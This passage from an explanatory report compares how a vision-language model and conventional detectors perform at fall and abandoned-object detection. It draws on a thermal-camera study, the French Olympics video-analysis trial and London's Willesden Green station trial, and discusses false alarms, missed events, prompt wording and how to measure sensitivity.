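The model had apparently recognised many of the falls it rejected. With the sentence in place, it missed 20 staged falls at home, but in 16 of those cases its explanation described someone losing balance or collapsing. Removing the sentence changed the answers, which supports these explanations.

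The sentence brought very little benefit. It stopped the model from reporting two deliberate lie-downs, which would only have prompted a spoken question that the person could answer. It also stopped the model from reporting 13 falls behind furniture or below the frame, where someone could lie hurt just as easily as in the middle of the room. On these results, a fall alarm works better without the sentence.

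However, the false-alarm rate without the sentence is less certain than it looks in the table. Junca and Junca ran the shorter prompt on only a fifth of the ordinary clips, equivalent to about 14 hours. By the formula above, zero alarms in 14 hours is compatible with a true rate of about six a day. They could settle this with little extra work by running the remaining 322 clips.

A sentence like this acts as an alarm threshold, and its effect depends on the camera's position. It made some sense for a low camera behind a bed, but in the laboratory the model also applied it to people at the bottom edge of the picture. Junca and Junca suggest having the model report only observations, such as where the person ended up and whether the landing was visible, and using ordinary software to apply the alarm rules for that room.

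### Repeats, updates and delays

Junca and Junca set the model's temperature to 0, which is supposed to make it choose the most probable answer every time, but when they sent it all 1,001 laboratory clips again, 41 answers (about 4%) changed. Nearly all 41 were for clips of falls, and the answer changed for almost one fall in ten. The overall agreement of 96% overstates the model's consistency on falls, because more than half the clips were harmless and the model nearly always called them harmless.

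Counting a clip as a fall if the model reported one in response to either of two requests raised sensitivity from 67% to 72%, with no false alarms on the 499 harmless clips. The second request recovered only about one in seven of the missed falls. The model repeated most of its misses, much as the text models studied by Tan and colleagues made self-consistent errors, giving the same wrong answer repeatedly.

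Changing the model made more difference than asking twice. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86% of the held-out falls, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80% and the newest version 69%. None flagged a harmless clip from the same two people. An operator whose provider switches to a newer version could lose a fifth of the detections without changing anything in the home.

Lower resolution also reduced the newest model's sensitivity, to 48% when the laboratory images were averaged down to 16 by 12 pixels and to 34% at 8 by 6. The coarser images caused few false alarms, so a household with a cheaper, lower-resolution sensor might not notice that the system was missing more falls.

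The median reply time for a home clip was 21 seconds, and one in ten replies took more than 74 seconds. During part of the study, the service took minutes to reply or did not reply. A delay of 21 seconds matters little for someone who might otherwise lie on the floor for an hour, but a device that would otherwise wait indefinitely for a reply needs a fallback.

### Good in the laboratory, unusable at home

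For comparison, Junca and Junca built two conventional detectors, one that applies a hand-written rule about how far and how fast the top of the warm shape drops, and a small classifier trained on the laboratory recordings. Both easily beat Gemini in the laboratory, but not in the home.

| Detector | Held-out laboratory falls | Harmless laboratory clips flagged | Home falls in view | False alarms a day at home |
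| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descent rule | 94% | 1.1% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 1.1% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, full prompt | 69% | 0% | 4 of 9 | 0 (upper limit 1.2) |

The detectors flagged 19% and 11% of the ordinary home clips, compared with 1.1% of the harmless laboratory clips, an increase that could not have been predicted from the laboratory results.

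The comparison somewhat favours Gemini, which received sound and the full thermal picture, while the detectors received no sound and only 32 by 24 pixels. Junca and Junca also didn't try stricter thresholds for the detectors in the home. Resolution alone doesn't explain the gap, though, because Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged only one of 73 ordinary clips when it received 32 by 24 pixels with sound.

Earlier sensors had the same problem. In the test mentioned in the opening section, which Bagalà and colleagues published in 2012, wearable motion sensors missed many falls and raised false alarms daily. Junca and Junca also cite a camera algorithm that matched the best results on simulated falls but did much worse on months of home video. Another detector they cite, based on sound, raised 32 false alarms an hour. Its developers cut this to five by also using the height of the sound's source.

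Long recordings also show what causes false alarms. *TaFall* (2026) describes a conventional thermal detector that its developers ran in real homes. After one resident left the frame, the detector mistook the warm patch on the bed for a body. When someone moved quickly, it mistook the lower half of the body for the whole person. Designers of a staged test are unlikely to include a bed that someone has just left unless they already know about the problem.

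### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

Public places have had larger trials. A French law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live camera images at large sports and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics. Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. The independent Comité d'évaluation assessed the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

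The software probably used conventional detectors rather than VLMs, since the committee describes algorithms trained for particular events, with detection zones and thresholds that staff adjusted for each camera.

Detection of people on the ground after a fall was among the worst results, and the committee calls it very clearly unsatisfactory. Only the police and Cannes tested this function. During set-up, the police found that the software confused a person with any object of similar size, and they dropped the function before live use. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person. It also had trouble distinguishing people who had fallen from those who had sat or lain down on purpose.

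Results for abandoned objects were uneven. The table shows the alerts that the two transport operators received during the Olympics.

| Operator | Alerts | Correct under the software's rule | Useful to staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNCF | 270 | 102 | 21 |
| RATP | 193 | 42 | 2 |

At SNCF, 102 alerts were correct and 168 were false, a precision of 38%. However, 81 of the correct alerts were for cleaning equipment, which was unattended but of no interest to security staff. Counting only the objects worth checking, precision was 8%. Most of the false alerts came from station furniture (94) or from reflections, puddles and changes in light (35). After staff adjusted the software, heavy rain at the start of the Games and extra furniture had changed the stations.

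Some errors came from the "nobody is near it" rule described earlier. The law bars the software from identifying people, so it could not tell an owner from a stranger. It counted an abandoned bag as attended if anyone stood close to it, and an attended bag as abandoned if the owner stood just outside the picture. More seriously, the software sometimes classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

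The number of alerts was another problem. During the Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms of all kinds. Police officers, working one to a shift, dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. After the town raised the alarm thresholds and chose better-placed cameras, officers found the system much easier to use. Participants in the trial rarely measured misses, so the effect of the higher thresholds on missed hazards is unknown.

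Neither company's software marked on the live image what had triggered an alert. RATP would have liked such markings, while SNCF preferred staff to examine the picture without being influenced. Gemini's written answers in the thermal study gave similar information about what lay behind an alert. In the laboratory, 99% of its correct fall reports gave the time of the landing to within a second. A guard or carer can check that time by opening the clip, whereas an attention map gives them nothing as easy to check.

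The French Senate concluded in February 2025 that the experiment's results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. In April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because the amendment had no link to the transport bill that contained it, as the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes in a court filing. Parliament later extended the experiment to the end of 2027.

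In 2026, the government proposed a further extension, to 31 December 2030, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that one senator objected that the software gave uneven results on abandoned objects and did not work for crowd movements, while the interior minister called it indispensable. The extension became law on 18 August 2026. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026) reports that the law also covers some buildings open to the public, and that the Constitutional Council limited each authorisation for permanently threatened sites to a renewable period of three months. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the Council upheld almost everything else in the law.

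### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes separate detection models for events such as a person on the floor, a person on the track and an unattended item. Staff acted out the events to provide training examples. The models were almost certainly conventional detectors too.

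In its review, TfL counted 76 alerts for unattended items and called the results promising, but it didn't report how many of the 76 were real, and its totals include the staged tests. It gave no total for people on the floor. The software found several customers who had fallen and needed help, but it also raised alerts for people sitting on the platform edge and for rough sleepers at the entrances. Staff may want to know about all of these people, but only the cases of customers who had fallen are evidence about fall detection.

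Supervisors could mark each alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. In principle, these labels are enough to calculate precision for every kind of event. But using the system was voluntary, and some supervisors responded hours or days late. TfL therefore set the software to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour without a response, so an acknowledged alert might be one that nobody had looked at.

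Staff received about 55 alerts a day and responded to fewer of them as the trial went on. The litter alert was very accurate and would have scored well on a benchmark, but TfL switched it off because its many correct reports of newspapers and paper cups annoyed staff.

The trial also had failures unrelated to recognition. A faulty processor stopped some alerts from appearing, and the team noticed only after a few days. Another outage lasted several days because the router's SIM card had reached its data limit. A system with 95% sensitivity that is offline for three days in a month detects only about 86% of events, assuming they are spread evenly. TfL later added reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames it was sending.

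In early 2025, TfL was looking for more stations where it could test platform-safety software, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*.

### What carries over to a VLM

The French and British error rates can't be applied to VLMs, because VLMs fail in different ways from the systems in those trials. A VLM would probably be less likely to mistake a puddle for a suitcase or a pavement for a person, since it has learned from a far wider range of pictures. An operator could also tell it in one sentence to ignore benches and cleaning equipment. If it followed that instruction perfectly, the 270 SNCF alerts would fall to 95, and the 21 useful ones would make up 22% of the total instead of 8%.

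The thermal study suggests that such sentences can make a model miss real hazards. SNCF staff wanted alerts for opaque rubbish bags because something could be hidden inside them. A model told to ignore cleaning equipment might dismiss those bags too, as Gemini dismissed people who fell near the edge of the picture. The operator would immediately notice fewer false alarms but might never learn about the missed bags.

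A VLM would still face difficulties that come from the task itself, such as an item's owner being outside the picture. Rain and temporary furniture might affect a VLM less than they affected the French software, but that needs testing in the station where the model will run.

### Counting the alarms that never came

False alarms are easy to count because each one leaves a record, whereas a missed event goes unrecorded unless somebody finds it another way. The Comité d'évaluation points out that measuring misses properly requires people to watch all the video and compare what they find with the alerts. The operators seldom had the time or staff for this. The committee repeatedly asked them to check samples instead, but only some did, and only occasionally.

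Random samples work poorly for rare events. The twenty cameras in the opening example record one fall a month, so a reviewer who checked a random 1% of the clips would expect to find one fall about every eight years.

SNCF compared its alerts with incidents that staff had reported in other ways. It found no reported incident that matched the events, cameras and times in the trial. This is reassuring only to the extent that staff would have noticed and reported such an incident. With enough reports, the method gives an estimate of sensitivity. If carers independently discovered 15 falls in a year and the system had raised an alarm for 12 of them, its sensitivity on those falls would be 80%, though it might be lower for falls that carers don't discover.

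The thermal study shows why a system's own alarms are a poor way to find test cases. The session with the nine visible falls was missing from the project's records. Junca and Junca found it because the model had flagged four of the falls, and they labelled every clip from that day by hand. If the model had missed all nine, they might have counted the afternoon as ordinary activity with no false alarms.

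TfL's team watched hours of recorded video to find fare evasion that the software had missed, then used those cases to improve the models. Alerts then rose sharply, which suggests that the earlier version had missed many cases. However, TfL gives no miss rate, and this approach depends on the event being common. The system raised more than 26,000 fare evasion alerts in eleven months, whereas a reviewer could watch for weeks without seeing a fall.

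The practical alternative for rare events is to stage them in the real place, as the French committee had wanted. This works better for bags than for falls, because a bag that an employee leaves by a pillar looks the same as one that a traveller forgets. By the earlier calculation for falls, a system that reported all of 59 bags left in varied places and at varied times would pass a test for a miss rate of at most 5%. Staged falls in the actual room would at least show whether the camera covers the floor, whether the prompt suits the camera's position and whether an alarm reaches someone.
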